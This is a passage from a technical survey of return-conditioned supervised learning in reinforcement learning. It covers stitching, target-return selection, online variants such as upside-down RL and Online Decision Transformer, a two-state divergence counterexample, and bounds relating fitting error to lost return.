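Dynamic programming has its own demanding requirement, on the model rather than the data. Q-learning with a network computes updated values from its current estimate and fits the network to them. The guarantees for this procedure need *Bellman completeness*, which means that the network can represent the result of updating every Q-function it can represent. It is not enough for the network to be able to represent the final, correct Q-function.

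Zhou and colleagues construct a family of environments in which Q-learning can need a much larger network than a return-conditioned policy. The best policy and its Q-values are simple functions of the state, and a network with a fixed number of hidden units can represent them for any number of states. The rewards are much more irregular. If the Q-network starts with an estimate of zero everywhere, the targets for its first update are the rewards, so it has to represent them before it can reach the simple Q-values. A network with one hidden layer needs a number of hidden units proportional to the number of states to do this. A return-conditioned policy doesn't have to represent the rewards, so the fixed number is enough, provided that the data include an optimal episode.

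A larger network doesn't automatically solve the problem, because it can also represent more Q-functions, and each of those needs a representable update. In outline, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Return-conditioned policy | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| The data must contain | the requested return, reasonably often | the transitions that the best policy uses |
| The model must represent | the action probabilities for each return | the Q-values and every update to them |
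| The environment | must be nearly deterministic | can be random |
| The operator must supply | a good target return | no target |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues regard the modelling assumption for return conditioning as simpler than the one for dynamic programming, though the two aren't directly comparable. But return conditioning can need far more data, because the number of episodes it requires can grow exponentially with their length, while the number of transitions that dynamic programming requires does not.

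### Choosing the target return

The operator doesn't usually know the best return the data can support, so researchers commonly try several targets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave Decision Transformer targets of 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 on HalfCheetah, ran 100 test episodes for each setting and random seed, and reported the best result. They tuned the other methods in the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But tuning by test runs defeats the purpose of offline reinforcement learning, since a hospital, for example, can't try three targets on its patients.

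Another solution is to have the model predict which returns are attainable. Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a 2022 system that plays dozens of Atari games with one network, predicts a probability for each possible return and multiplies it by a weight that rises exponentially with the return. Suppose the network gives returns of 10, 20 and 30 probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and the weight is $e^{R/3}$. After reweighting, the probabilities are about 3%, 56% and 40%. The program samples a target from these, so the target is usually high but is never a return to which the network gives zero probability. The preference for short paths in the graph puzzle works the same way.

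In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the usual rule of lowering the requested return by each reward received. At every step, their method instead requests the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode earned from the current state at that step. They prove that in a deterministic environment the resulting policy is never worse than one that follows the usual rule.

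In the junction example, the best recorded return is 0 from the start and 1 from the junction. The policy therefore reaches the junction half the time and then takes the right exit, so its average return is 0.5, compared with 0 for the standard loop. The data still don't show which turn to take at the start, because both turns led to a return of 0. Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that improve on the behaviour policy only once, where an action can look bad because the recorded agent acted badly afterwards.

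To fix this, Liu and colleagues relabel the data before training. Working backwards through each episode, they replace the return-to-go $g_h$ at step $h$ with

$$\max\{\, r_h + f(s_{h+1}),\;\; r_h + g_{h+1} \,\}$$

where $f(s_{h+1})$ is the highest label that any episode has at the next state, and $g_{h+1}$ is this episode's own new label there. In the example, the turn that leads to the junction now gets a label of 0 + 1 = 1, the other turn keeps its 0, and a request for 1 always selects the correct turn. In a deterministic environment, $H-1$ passes of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that uses only the behaviour policy's actions.

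The formula closely resembles the Q-learning target, so the guarantee comes from reintroducing a mild form of dynamic programming. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still fail in random environments.

With many states, a network has to estimate the highest return. Liu and colleagues compare expectile regression, which Reinformer also uses, with quantile regression, which doesn't square the errors. In both, a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. If half the episodes from a state earned 0 and half earned 1, the expectile at $\alpha = 0.9$ is 0.9, a return that no episode earned, while the quantile is 1.

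The value of $\alpha$ has to match how rare the good returns are. In a point maze where 10% of the episodes reached the goal, the method stitched successfully with $\alpha = 0.95$ and failed with 0.85. When only 1% reached it, 0.99 worked and 0.90 failed. The operator has to choose $\alpha$ instead of a target return, and $\alpha$ depends on the data in a less obvious way.

Liu and colleagues ran the two-layer network on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets with three fixed targets, at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. They then ran it with the learned target, using quantile regression and $\alpha = 0.99$ throughout:

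| | 70% | 90% | 110% | Learned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 38.7 |
| Walker medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 | 105.2 |
| Total of nine datasets | 490.6 | 523.7 | 502.7 | 601.9 |

No fixed target suits every dataset. Picking the best of the three separately for each dataset would give a total of 587, and the learned target does slightly better than this without any test runs. But its total also depends on $\alpha$, and was 559 with 0.9 and 623 with 0.999. The learned target helped Decision Transformer much less, raising its total from 673 to 688.

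The learned target did little for the harder AntMaze datasets. These are success rates in per cent, again with quantile regression:

| | Decision Transformer | With learned target | With learned target and Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 59.2 | 71.4 | 97.4 |
| Small maze, diverse data | 53.0 | 62.4 | 88.2 |
| Medium maze, diverse data | 0.0 | 3.4 | 48.4 |

A better target return is not enough if each action's label still reflects only what the recorded agent did afterwards. The last column adds learned Q-values, which a later section covers.

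### Generating the missing episodes

Zhou and colleagues add the missing episodes to the data. Their method, model-based return-conditioned supervised learning (MBRCSL), has four steps:

1. Train a *dynamics model* that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action.
2. Train a behaviour clone that sees only the current state.
3. Starting from recorded initial states, let the clone act inside the dynamics model, and keep each simulated episode whose predicted return exceeds the highest return in the data.
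4. Train a return-conditioned policy on the episodes kept.

Stitching happens in the third step. At the junction, the clone's choice doesn't depend on where it came from, so it takes the right exit about as often as in the two data sources combined. Some simulated episodes therefore run from the start to the point. All training is supervised, with no bootstrapping, so the method doesn't need Bellman completeness.

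MBRCSL was tested in a maze where half the episodes in the data took a long detour to the goal and the other half started on a shorter route but stopped partway. These episodes averaged 40.7 points, and the best scored 71.8. MBRCSL averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for Decision Transformer, 54.0 for filtered behaviour cloning and 34.8 for CQL. MOPO, which trains a value-based agent inside a learned dynamics model, came closest with 77.9, but its standard deviation over four seeds was 42 points.

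They also used three simulated robot-arm tasks with two phases each, such as opening a drawer and then grasping the object inside. No recorded episode performs both phases. Success rates over four seeds were:

| | MBRCSL | Behaviour clone alone | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 48% | 7% | 22% | 0% |
| Closed drawer | 51% | 38% | 11% | 0% |
| Blocked drawer | 68% | 61% | 34% | 0% |

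On the two drawer tasks, most of the success came from the cloned policy, a diffusion model that can represent several different behaviours in the same state. After finishing one phase, it followed the behaviour in the data from that point. The large gain from filtering the simulated episodes by return was on the pick-and-place task.

The method replaces real episodes with simulated ones, which are easier to produce, but good episodes remain just as rare. In the four-state example, the clone would still take the rewarded action in the good room one time in ten, and most of the simulated episodes that beat the record would go through the mediocre room. Keeping only the highest predicted returns could also favour episodes in which errors in the dynamics model inflate the return. Zhou and colleagues leave random environments and larger tasks as open problems.

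### Stitching as generalisation

Ghugare and colleagues point out that researchers use "stitching" for several abilities. One is finding a good path that is rare in the data, as in the four-state example. Another is improving the policy repeatedly, beyond the behaviour that produced the data. Ghugare and colleagues focus on a third, which is connecting a state to a goal when the two never occur in the same episode, as in the junction example.

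They treat this as a problem of generalisation. Suppose several policies collected the data, and one goes from state 2 to state 3 while another goes from 3 to 4. A single behaviour clone trained on all the data visits each state as often as the original policies did on average, but it sometimes goes from 2 through 3 to 4, which none of them ever did. The pair "in state 2, with goal 4" can therefore occur under the clone but never appears in the training data, however much data there is. Supervised learning guarantees good predictions only on examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so the guarantee doesn't cover this pair.

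To test this, they collected new maze datasets in which each data-collecting policy stayed within its own region, then tested the trained models on journeys between regions. Decision Transformer and the two-layer network, both conditioned on goals, mostly failed. Giving Decision Transformer ten times as much data or more layers barely helped.

Their remedy changes the training data. They group similar states into clusters and replace the goal in some training examples. They pick a random state from the original goal's cluster, possibly from another episode, and take a later state from that state's episode as the new goal. For example, if an action led towards state 3 and another episode went from near state 3 to state 4, the action becomes an example of how to reach state 4. This improved both networks on five of six maze tasks, and the largest gain across all their tests was a factor of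 2.5.

They also tried it with returns, in a task where the agent collects two keys for 1 point each and then goes back to the start. Each of the policies that produced the data collected only one key, and the operator requested a return of 2. The change also helped in this task, which used images as input. However, it relies on a measure of which states are close, and two points on opposite sides of a thin wall may be close together even though the walk between them is long.

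Newer work questions how much stitching depends on bootstrapping. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues trained agents to move boxes around a grid in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025). They compared Q-functions fitted by bootstrapping with *Monte Carlo* ones fitted directly to the recorded outcomes. In one setting, the agents learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the bootstrapped agent was nearly perfect and the Monte Carlo agents did much worse. With four boxes, even the bootstrapped agent never succeeded, often because it moved some boxes ahead and left others behind, creating arrangements it had never seen in training.

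In another setting, the agents trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo agents did nearly as well on the new task as in training, and enlarging the network narrowed the remaining gap more than switching to bootstrapping did.

This seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues' finding that extra layers don't help, but the experiments were very different. The box-moving agents learned Q-functions and gathered 500 million steps of their own experience, while Ghugare and colleagues trained policies on fixed datasets with gaps between regions. The agents in the three-box test also never had to enter a state that training had not covered. Bortkiewicz and colleagues did not test return-conditioned policies, so their results don't show whether a larger network would help such a policy earn a return that is absent from its data.

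## Learning online from the agent's own episodes

An agent that can act is not stuck with somebody else's records. If its data contain no high returns, it can go and earn some. The 2019 methods all learned this way, in a loop:

```
fill a buffer with a few random episodes
repeat:
    label each step in the buffer with its return-to-go
    fit the policy to the buffer by supervised learning
    pick a target slightly above the best returns so far
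    run the policy with that target, sampling its actions
    add the new episodes to the buffer
```

An episode that misses its target return is still useful for training, because its label is the return it earned. But no training step directly increases the return, so any improvement has to come from the choice of target and from which episodes the buffer keeps.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

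In the version by Srivastava and colleagues, the buffer keeps a fixed number of the highest-return episodes so far. This steers learning towards high returns, though the agent may forget how to achieve low ones.

To set an exploratory command, the program takes the few best episodes in the buffer. It sets the desired horizon to their average length and draws the desired return at random between their mean return and one standard deviation above it. If the top five episodes earned 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 points, the desired return falls between 100 and about 114. For evaluation, the program requests their mean return.

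The experiments compared the method with standard algorithms on four tasks that others had already solved, using 20 runs each. Two of these algorithms, A2C and DDPG, train a policy alongside a value function.

| Task | Result in 2019 |
|---|---|
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | solved, with an average above 200; level with a deep Q-network, behind A2C |
| TakeCover (dodge fireballs, from screen images) | well ahead of the deep Q-network and A2C |
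| Swimmer (a three-link swimming robot) | ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| Double pendulum (balance two links on a cart) | much slower than the others; most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300, but some failed |

The method compared best with the standard algorithms when Srivastava and colleagues withheld all the reward until the last step of each episode. The standard algorithms became unstable, became very slow or failed completely. On LunarLander only one of them, a version of A2C, still learned well, and only with a few of the settings tried. The upside-down agent kept most of its performance because the label on an early action is the total reward that followed it, regardless of when that reward arrived. Bootstrapping algorithms, by contrast, have to pass the final reward back one step or a few steps at a time.

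### Reward-conditioned policies

In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar and colleagues reached almost the same loop from a policy-improvement objective. They look for a policy that maximises the average return while the episodes it produces stay close to the old policy's, as measured by the KL divergence. If $\tau$ is an episode and $Z$ its return, the solution is

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau, Z) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau, Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}$$

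where $\beta$ depends on how tight the limit is. An earlier method, advantage-weighted regression, uses weights of this kind directly: it imitates each past action in proportion to an exponential of its advantage. Most of the weight can then fall on a few examples, which makes training noisy. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by splitting the formula in two:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau \mid Z) = p_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p_{\text{new}}(Z) \propto p_{\text{old}}(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}$$

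On the left, episodes with a given return should be distributed as they were before, which is what supervised learning with the return as an input aims for. On the right, the agent should request high returns more often than it earned them, so all the improvement comes from the choice of target return. If 70% of episodes earned 0, 25% earned 1 and 5% earned 2, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the agent should request those returns 13%, 35% and 52% of the time.

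This argument has two gaps. Reweighting can't give any probability to a return that never occurred, because that return has probability zero in the old distribution. In practice the program fits a normal distribution to the targets, and its upper tail extends past the highest return seen so far. The left-hand formula also assumes the policy controls the whole episode, which is untrue when luck plays a part.

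The advantage-conditioned variant replaces the return with the amount by which it beat expectations:

$$Z_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t}\, r_{t'} - V(s_t)$$

A return of 50 is poor from a state where the average is 60 but excellent from one where it is 20, and the advantage distinguishes these cases. The same derivation applies at each state. Kumar and colleagues train the value function partly by bootstrapping.

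With five runs per task, the advantage-conditioned version clearly beat the return-conditioned one on all four benchmark tasks. It also beat TRPO and matched or beat PPO, but did worse than the best methods of the time. The return-conditioned version learned a good policy only on LunarLander. Both versions improved substantially when Kumar and colleagues added exponential weights to the supervised loss, even though the main appeal of the derivation was that the loss was unweighted. With the weights, the advantage-conditioned version matched advantage-weighted regression.

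On LunarLander, the advantage-conditioned version scored 238, while the first version of upside-down reinforcement learning scored about 150. A later version by Srivastava and colleagues averaged more than 200, so implementation accounted for much of that gap.

The run-time loop may be a weakness of the return-conditioned version. The program draws a target once and holds it fixed for the whole episode, while the training labels shrink as the episode goes on. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of 1 point per step. Late states appear in training only with small labels, but at run time the agent reaches them with the original large target.

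### What drives improvement, and what stalls it

In a deterministic environment, as shown earlier, a policy that fit its data perfectly would earn exactly the return requested, so the agent would stop improving. If its best episode earned 120 points, a request for 120 would produce 120 again, and no recorded episode would match a request for 121. The agent can improve only if the policy does something that isn't in its recorded episodes.

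New behaviour comes from two sources, noise and generalisation. Because the agent samples its actions, its episodes scatter around the recorded ones, and the returns in a buffer that keeps the best episodes gradually rise. To illustrate generalisation, Srivastava and colleagues imagine an agent that has hit a ball a few times and seen how fast it went, and so should be able to infer that a higher speed takes a harder hit. This works if better returns come from more of the same behaviour, but is much less likely to work if they need a different kind of behaviour, such as a detour that gives no reward until the end.

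Kumar and colleagues expected exploration to be one of the main difficulties, since the policy might not generalise to higher returns. Srivastava and colleagues report that badly chosen commands can slow or stall learning because the new episodes are too similar to the old ones. One of their 20 double-pendulum runs stalled at the start. They also thought their tasks were fairly forgiving, with few action dimensions and enough randomness to produce new behaviour.

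The network can also learn to ignore the command, so that asking for a higher return has no effect. Both teams found that appending the command to the state worked poorly or unreliably, so they used the command to multiply signals inside the network, which makes it harder to ignore. Arulkumaran and colleagues also mention interference from earlier learning, and found it useful to reset the weights of more complex agents.

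### A guarantee for reaching goals

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies the same loop with goal states instead of returns. The agent is given a goal state, tries to be in that state when the episode ends, and then relabels each action with every later state. An episode of 50 states therefore gives 1,225 training examples. Most cover short distances, since 49 pairs of states are one step apart and only one pair is 49 steps apart. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (2023) identifies this skew in three test environments.

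Let $J(\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches its goal, and $J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi)$ the log-likelihood it gives to the relabelled actions. In the simplified case where the only relabelled goal is the last state, Ghosh and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\,\alpha^2 + C$$

Here $T$ is the episode length, $C$ doesn't depend on the new policy, and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, meaning the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of actions. Supervised learning therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate, as long as the policy doesn't change much. The change has to be very small, because with 50 steps and $\alpha = 0.01$ the penalty is already 0.98, almost as large as the highest possible success rate of 1.

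A stronger result holds for deterministic environments. If the data-collecting policy tries every action, and the new policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best supervised fit everywhere, its success rate is less than $\varepsilon T$ below the optimum. The agent doesn't need to collect any further episodes for this to hold.

### The two-state counterexample

A lower bound can rise while the success rate falls. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a one-step environment with two states and two actions. The agent starts in state 0, and its goal is state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to state 1. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to state 0. The best policy takes the action that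 matches the goal and succeeds with probability $\alpha$.

Start from that best policy, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1,000 episodes. In 500 the goal is state 0, and 300 of these get there. In the other 500 the goal is state 1, but 200 end in state 0 by accident. Relabelling turns those 200 misses into demonstrations of how to reach state 0, so 40% of the examples for that goal show the wrong action. The new policy takes the right action 60% of the time, and its success rate is

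$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

One round of training takes the agent from 0.60 to 0.52, while acting at random gives 0.50. Later rounds change nothing, because the two goals' policies still average to an even split between the actions and each round therefore gives 60% again. A random policy also reaches 0.52 after one round. "Diverge" here means that the policy moves away from the optimum and stays away.

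Ghosh and colleagues' bound still holds, but it doesn't help. The best policy gives zero probability to the 200 mislabelled actions, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity.

In general the loop loses $(2\alpha - 1)(1 - \alpha)$:

| Reliability $\alpha$ | Best policy | After any number of rounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.080 |
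| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Štrupl and colleagues prove that the loop can't converge to the best policy if, one step from the end, two goals need different actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes a perfect fit.

The loss disappears as the environment becomes deterministic. The 2025 follow-up by Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues proves this more generally, but also shows that stability can fail when the environment is already random. In one of their examples, a tiny change in the transition probabilities makes the success rate jump. When the loop repeats indefinitely, their guarantees for the plain version cover only special cases, such as a deterministic environment with a single best policy. They could treat the general case only by mixing a little uniform randomness into every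 update, which keeps every action available. These results all assume finitely many states, unlimited data and no neural network.

Their analysis also suggests that when the environment is nearly deterministic, one round is as good as any larger finite number of rounds. Repeating the loop is then useful mainly because real data are limited, and each round gathers episodes that the earlier ones lacked.

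### Undoing the averaging

The 200 accidents are an example of the averaging step that Eysenbach and colleagues identified, in which training pools the behaviour for all goals before it improves the policy for each one. Ghosh and colleagues had argued that repeating the loop is necessary for good performance, but Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in some problems each repetition makes the policy worse. In a problem with three goals and three actions, the loop found the best policy for one goal but left the policies for the other two worse than when it started. In a small navigation task, an agent that pursued one goal nine times as often as the other failed to learn the best route to the rarer goal.

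The correction described earlier multiplies the old policy for a goal by the ratio between the goal-conditioned clone and a clone of the pooled behaviour. In the two-state example with $\alpha = 0.6$, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 for the right action and 0.4/0.5 for the wrong one, so each round multiplies the odds of the right action by 1.5. An agent that starts with a random policy takes the right action 98% of the time after ten rounds. The correction leaves the best policy unchanged.

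In longer tasks, an action's chance of reaching a goal also depends on which goal the agent pursued afterwards. To prove convergence despite this, Eysenbach and colleagues reuse an episode for another goal only if the policies for the two goals were about equally likely to produce it. They found this filter unnecessary in practice and left it out of the main experiments.

An agent with only one goal doesn't need the correction. If it always requests the same outcome while collecting data, there is nothing to average, and with exact updates the loop reaches the best policy for that outcome. This is reassuring when the aim is only a high return, since the agent then requests similar targets every time. But a very high return may still be the wrong outcome to request, as the long-shot bandit showed.

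### Online Decision Transformer

The loop can also start from a policy trained on a fixed dataset. In *Online Decision Transformer*, Qinqing Zheng, Amy Zhang and Aditya Grover first train a Decision Transformer offline and then let it collect its own episodes. The original model outputs a single action, which leaves no room for exploration, so theirs outputs a mean and a spread. The loss gains a term for the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its actions are:

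$$-\log \pi(a \mid s, g) \;-\; \lambda \times \text{entropy}$$

The program raises $\lambda$ when the entropy, averaged over a 20-step stretch or similar, falls below a set minimum, and lowers it otherwise.

The buffer starts with the best offline episodes, and each new episode replaces the oldest. After each episode, the program relabels the returns and makes 300 updates. The target return is fixed at twice an expert's return, which no episode can earn and which is much more ambitious than the target Srivastava and colleagues chose. In a test on Hopper, targets that rose with the returns in the buffer performed worse than the fixed target.

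The comparison method was IQL, the value-based method from the previous section, which also trained offline first. Normalised scores before and after 200,000 steps of online experience, averaged over ten runs, were:

| | Online DT, before | after | IQL, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 67.0 | 97.5 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| Walker medium-replay | 68.9 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 70.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.7 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
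| Total of eight locomotion datasets | 555.3 | 605.0 | 592.1 | 597.7 |
| AntMaze, small maze | 53.1 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 89.5 |

Online Decision Transformer gained nine times as much as IQL from online training on the locomotion datasets, but it started lower and finished with about the same score. Hopper medium alone accounts for more than 60% of its gain, and its HalfCheetah scores barely changed. SAC, a value-based method trained from scratch for the same 200,000 steps, beat both on HalfCheetah with a score of 55.7. SAC did much worse than Online Decision Transformer on Walker and on a four-legged robot.

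Two parts of the method were essential on Hopper. Without relabelling, the policy soon levelled off at mediocre performance. A version that output a single action improved for a while and then got worse.

Before online training, the return earned on Hopper rose with the requested return over a wide range. Afterwards, the policy earned about the same return whatever the request. The agent always collects data with the same requested return, and relabelling then trains the network to produce those same actions for whatever returns they earned, so over time the policies for different returns merge into one.

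### Policy gradients instead of relabelling

*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) summarises a criticism of the supervised loss that Yan and colleagues made in 2024. The loss teaches the network how the action should change with the requested return, but to improve, an agent needs to know how the return changes with the action. If the offline data are mediocre, the loss offers little guidance towards anything better. Yan and colleagues added a small correction from a learned Q-function, but their attempt with PPO did poorly.

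Luo and Zhu trace that failure to relabelling. PPO reuses a batch of data by weighting each action with the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Suppose the agent requested 7,200 points, took an action that had a 50% chance under that request, and earned 3,000. Relabelling changes the request to 3,000, under which the same action might have had a 5% chance. The formula then divides by 5% instead of 50%, so the weight is ten times too large. When they kept relabelling, the agent improved briefly on Hopper before its performance collapsed, and it never learned a task where a robot hand opens a door.

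They therefore keep the original request as the input and drop the supervised loss. Their main method is adapted from GRPO, an algorithm for training language models. The method picks states from earlier episodes where the policy is least certain, returns the simulator to each one, runs several short attempts from there, and makes the actions in the better-than-average attempts more likely. Scoring whole episodes, as GRPO does for text, failed on a four-legged robot because every action in an episode got the same credit.

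This method and a repaired version of PPO beat the earlier online Decision Transformers on several benchmarks. For its short attempts, GRPO needs a simulator that can be reset to a chosen state or, if none is available, a learned Q-function. The network still takes the return as an input, but it is now trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, using a policy gradient instead of fixed labels.

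## Fitting the network: optimisation and function approximation as limits

Most of the results so far describe a policy that fits its data perfectly. In practice the policy is a network of limited size, trained for a limited time on a limited dataset.

Return-conditioned methods start with an advantage in optimisation because their labels stay fixed. As in other supervised learning, the loss falls and levels off, and a larger network usually fits better. By contrast, van Hasselt and colleagues found that larger networks were less stable in Q-learning.

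A falling loss means only that the network predicts the recorded actions better. How much this improves the return depends on where the remaining errors are.

### Where return gets lost

Write $\pi^*$ for the best possible policy, $\pi_f$ for the perfectly fitted policy given the operator's request, and $\hat\pi$ for the network that training produces. The total shortfall has two parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_f)\big] + \big[J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

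The left bracket is the shortfall of the target policy, which comes from luck in the data, missing returns or a badly chosen request. Better training doesn't reduce it and can lower the average return. In the long-shot bandit, a perfectly fitted network given a request for 1 always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, while a network that ignored the request would copy the behaviour policy and earn 0.5.

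The right bracket is the cost of an imperfect fit, which has four possible causes:

- *Capacity.* No setting of the network's weights gives the target policy.
- *Finite data.* The weights that best fit the records differ from those that best fit the behaviour policy.
- *Optimisation error.* Training stops at weights that fit the records worse than the best available ones.
- *Unfamiliar states.* The agent's own mistakes take it to states that the records hardly cover.

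An engineer can check whether network size, the amount of data or training time is the limit by increasing each one. Errors in unfamiliar states are harder to detect, because held-out records come from the same behaviour policy as the training records and so miss the same states.

### From fitting error to lost return

Theorem 2 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues bounds the right bracket. It measures the fit by

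$$L(\hat\pi) = \text{average over } s, g \text{ of } \; \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,g)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s,g)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the exact conditional policy and the states and returns follow their frequencies in the data. This is the training loss minus the lowest value that any policy could reach. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The ideal policy $\pi_f$ visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the behaviour policy does.
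2. From every state, the behaviour policy earns the requested return-to-go with probability at least $\alpha$. (Theorem 1 required this only at the start of the episode.)

Then, for episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L(\hat\pi)}$$

The square root comes from converting KL divergence into a difference between probabilities. The two factors of $H$ arise as in Theorem 1, with wrong actions in place of surprises.

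Suppose an episode has 10 steps, the ideal policy visits the same states as the behaviour policy ($C = 1$), one case in a hundred earns the requested return ($\alpha = 0.01$), and the loss is 0.005, which is a very good fit. The bound is then

$$\frac{1}{0.01} \times 100 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 1{,}000$$

The return can't exceed 10, so this bound doesn't exclude any possible shortfall. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 point, the loss would have to be a million times smaller. Applying $C/\alpha$ to the loss before taking the square root gives a tighter bound, $H^2\sqrt{2CL/\alpha}$, but it is still 100 in this example.

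The calculation shows that a low average loss doesn't guarantee that a policy does well when the requested return is rare. The policy may still do well even though the bound is useless, because the network may fit the requested return as well as it fits the others, and a wrong action often loses much less than all the remaining reward.

Corollary 3 replaces the loss with its causes. It assumes a finite set $\Pi$ of possible policies whose log-probabilities differ by at most $c$, and a best member with loss at most $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$. With $N$ records, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

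$$\frac{CH^2}{\alpha}\,\big(E_{\text{data}} + E_{\text{capacity}}\big)$$

Here $E_{\text{data}}$, the fourth root of $c^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, comes from having finite data, and halving it requires 16 times as many records. $E_{\text{capacity}}$, the square root of $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, comes from the network's limited capacity, and more data doesn't reduce it. A larger network reduces $E_{\text{capacity}}$ but increases $|\Pi|$, and therefore $E_{\text{data}}$. Optimisation error doesn't appear because the corollary assumes that training finds the best fit to the records.

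For a network with a million 32-bit weights, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 22 million, while the D4RL locomotion datasets have at most 2 million steps. The corollary therefore can't explain why such networks work as well as they do. Brandfonbrener and colleagues draw a qualitative lesson from it, that if the set of policies is small and well structured, the network can learn from low-return episodes how to act when the operator requests a high return. For instance, the walking motion in a slow episode is mostly the same as in a fast one.

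Russo has a bound without the factor $1/\alpha$, for policies that condition on success. If $\Delta$ is the network's excess loss, added up over a successful episode, then its success rate differs from the ideal policy's by at most

$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$$

Here $M$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the ideal policy visits a state to how often that state appears in successful recorded episodes. (The paper's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses this version.) With deterministic transitions $M$ is 1, so there is no penalty for a difference between the recorded states and those the policy visits. Ten steps with an excess loss of 0.005 each give $\Delta = 0.05$, so the success rate is within 16 percentage points of the ideal.

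Randomness in the environment can make $M$ large. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent lands in an easy state, from which the behaviour policy always succeeds, or a hard one, from which it succeeds 1% of the time. The return-conditioned policy will land in the hard state half the time, but only about 1% of the successful records contain that state, so $M$ is about 50. With $\Delta = 0.05$, the bound exceeds 1.

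Rare success still affects Russo's bound, through $\Delta$. Russo counts errors only on successful episodes because success conditioning trains only on those, whereas a Decision Transformer trains on every episode. If one episode in a hundred succeeds, an average loss of 0.005 could mean a loss of 0.5 on the successes, which would make $\Delta$ as large as 5 and the bound useless again. Training only on the successes avoids this problem but leaves just 1,000 of every 100,000 episodes to learn from.

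### What the average loss hides

Suppose that in some state the recorded agent went left in 90% of the cases that ended with a low return and in 10% of those that ended with a high one. A network that fits this exactly has a loss of 0.325 whatever the mix of returns, because some uncertainty about the action always remains. Compare it with a network that ignores the requested return and predicts the overall share of left turns:

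| Share of high returns in the data | Loss, exact fit | Loss, return ignored | Left turns when asked for a high return (should be 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.471 | 82% |
| 1% | 0.325 | 0.342 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 0.325 | 0.327 | 90% |

In the last row, the network's loss is only half a per cent above the minimum, yet its response to the high-return request, the only one that matters, is almost completely wrong. Training does little to correct this because only about one in four batches of 256 examples contains a high-return case, and a slight improvement on the common cases reduces the loss as much as getting the rare ones right. Some later methods therefore give rare returns more weight during training, as the section on adding value estimates describes.

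### Capacity and regularisation

Emmons and colleagues studied how results depend on the width of their two-layer network and the amount of *dropout*, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step to discourage overfitting. They used one task from each of four groups. One group was Franka Kitchen, in which a simulated robot arm performs actions such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle, and the data are human demonstrations.

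Wider networks did better on Hopper's medium-expert data and on the kitchen task. The best networks were generally larger than is usual in online reinforcement learning or imitation learning, as Chen and colleagues also found for Decision Transformer. Both teams attribute this to one network having to learn the policy for every outcome it may be conditioned on. Even if the behaviour policy is simple, the policy conditional on an outcome may be complex.

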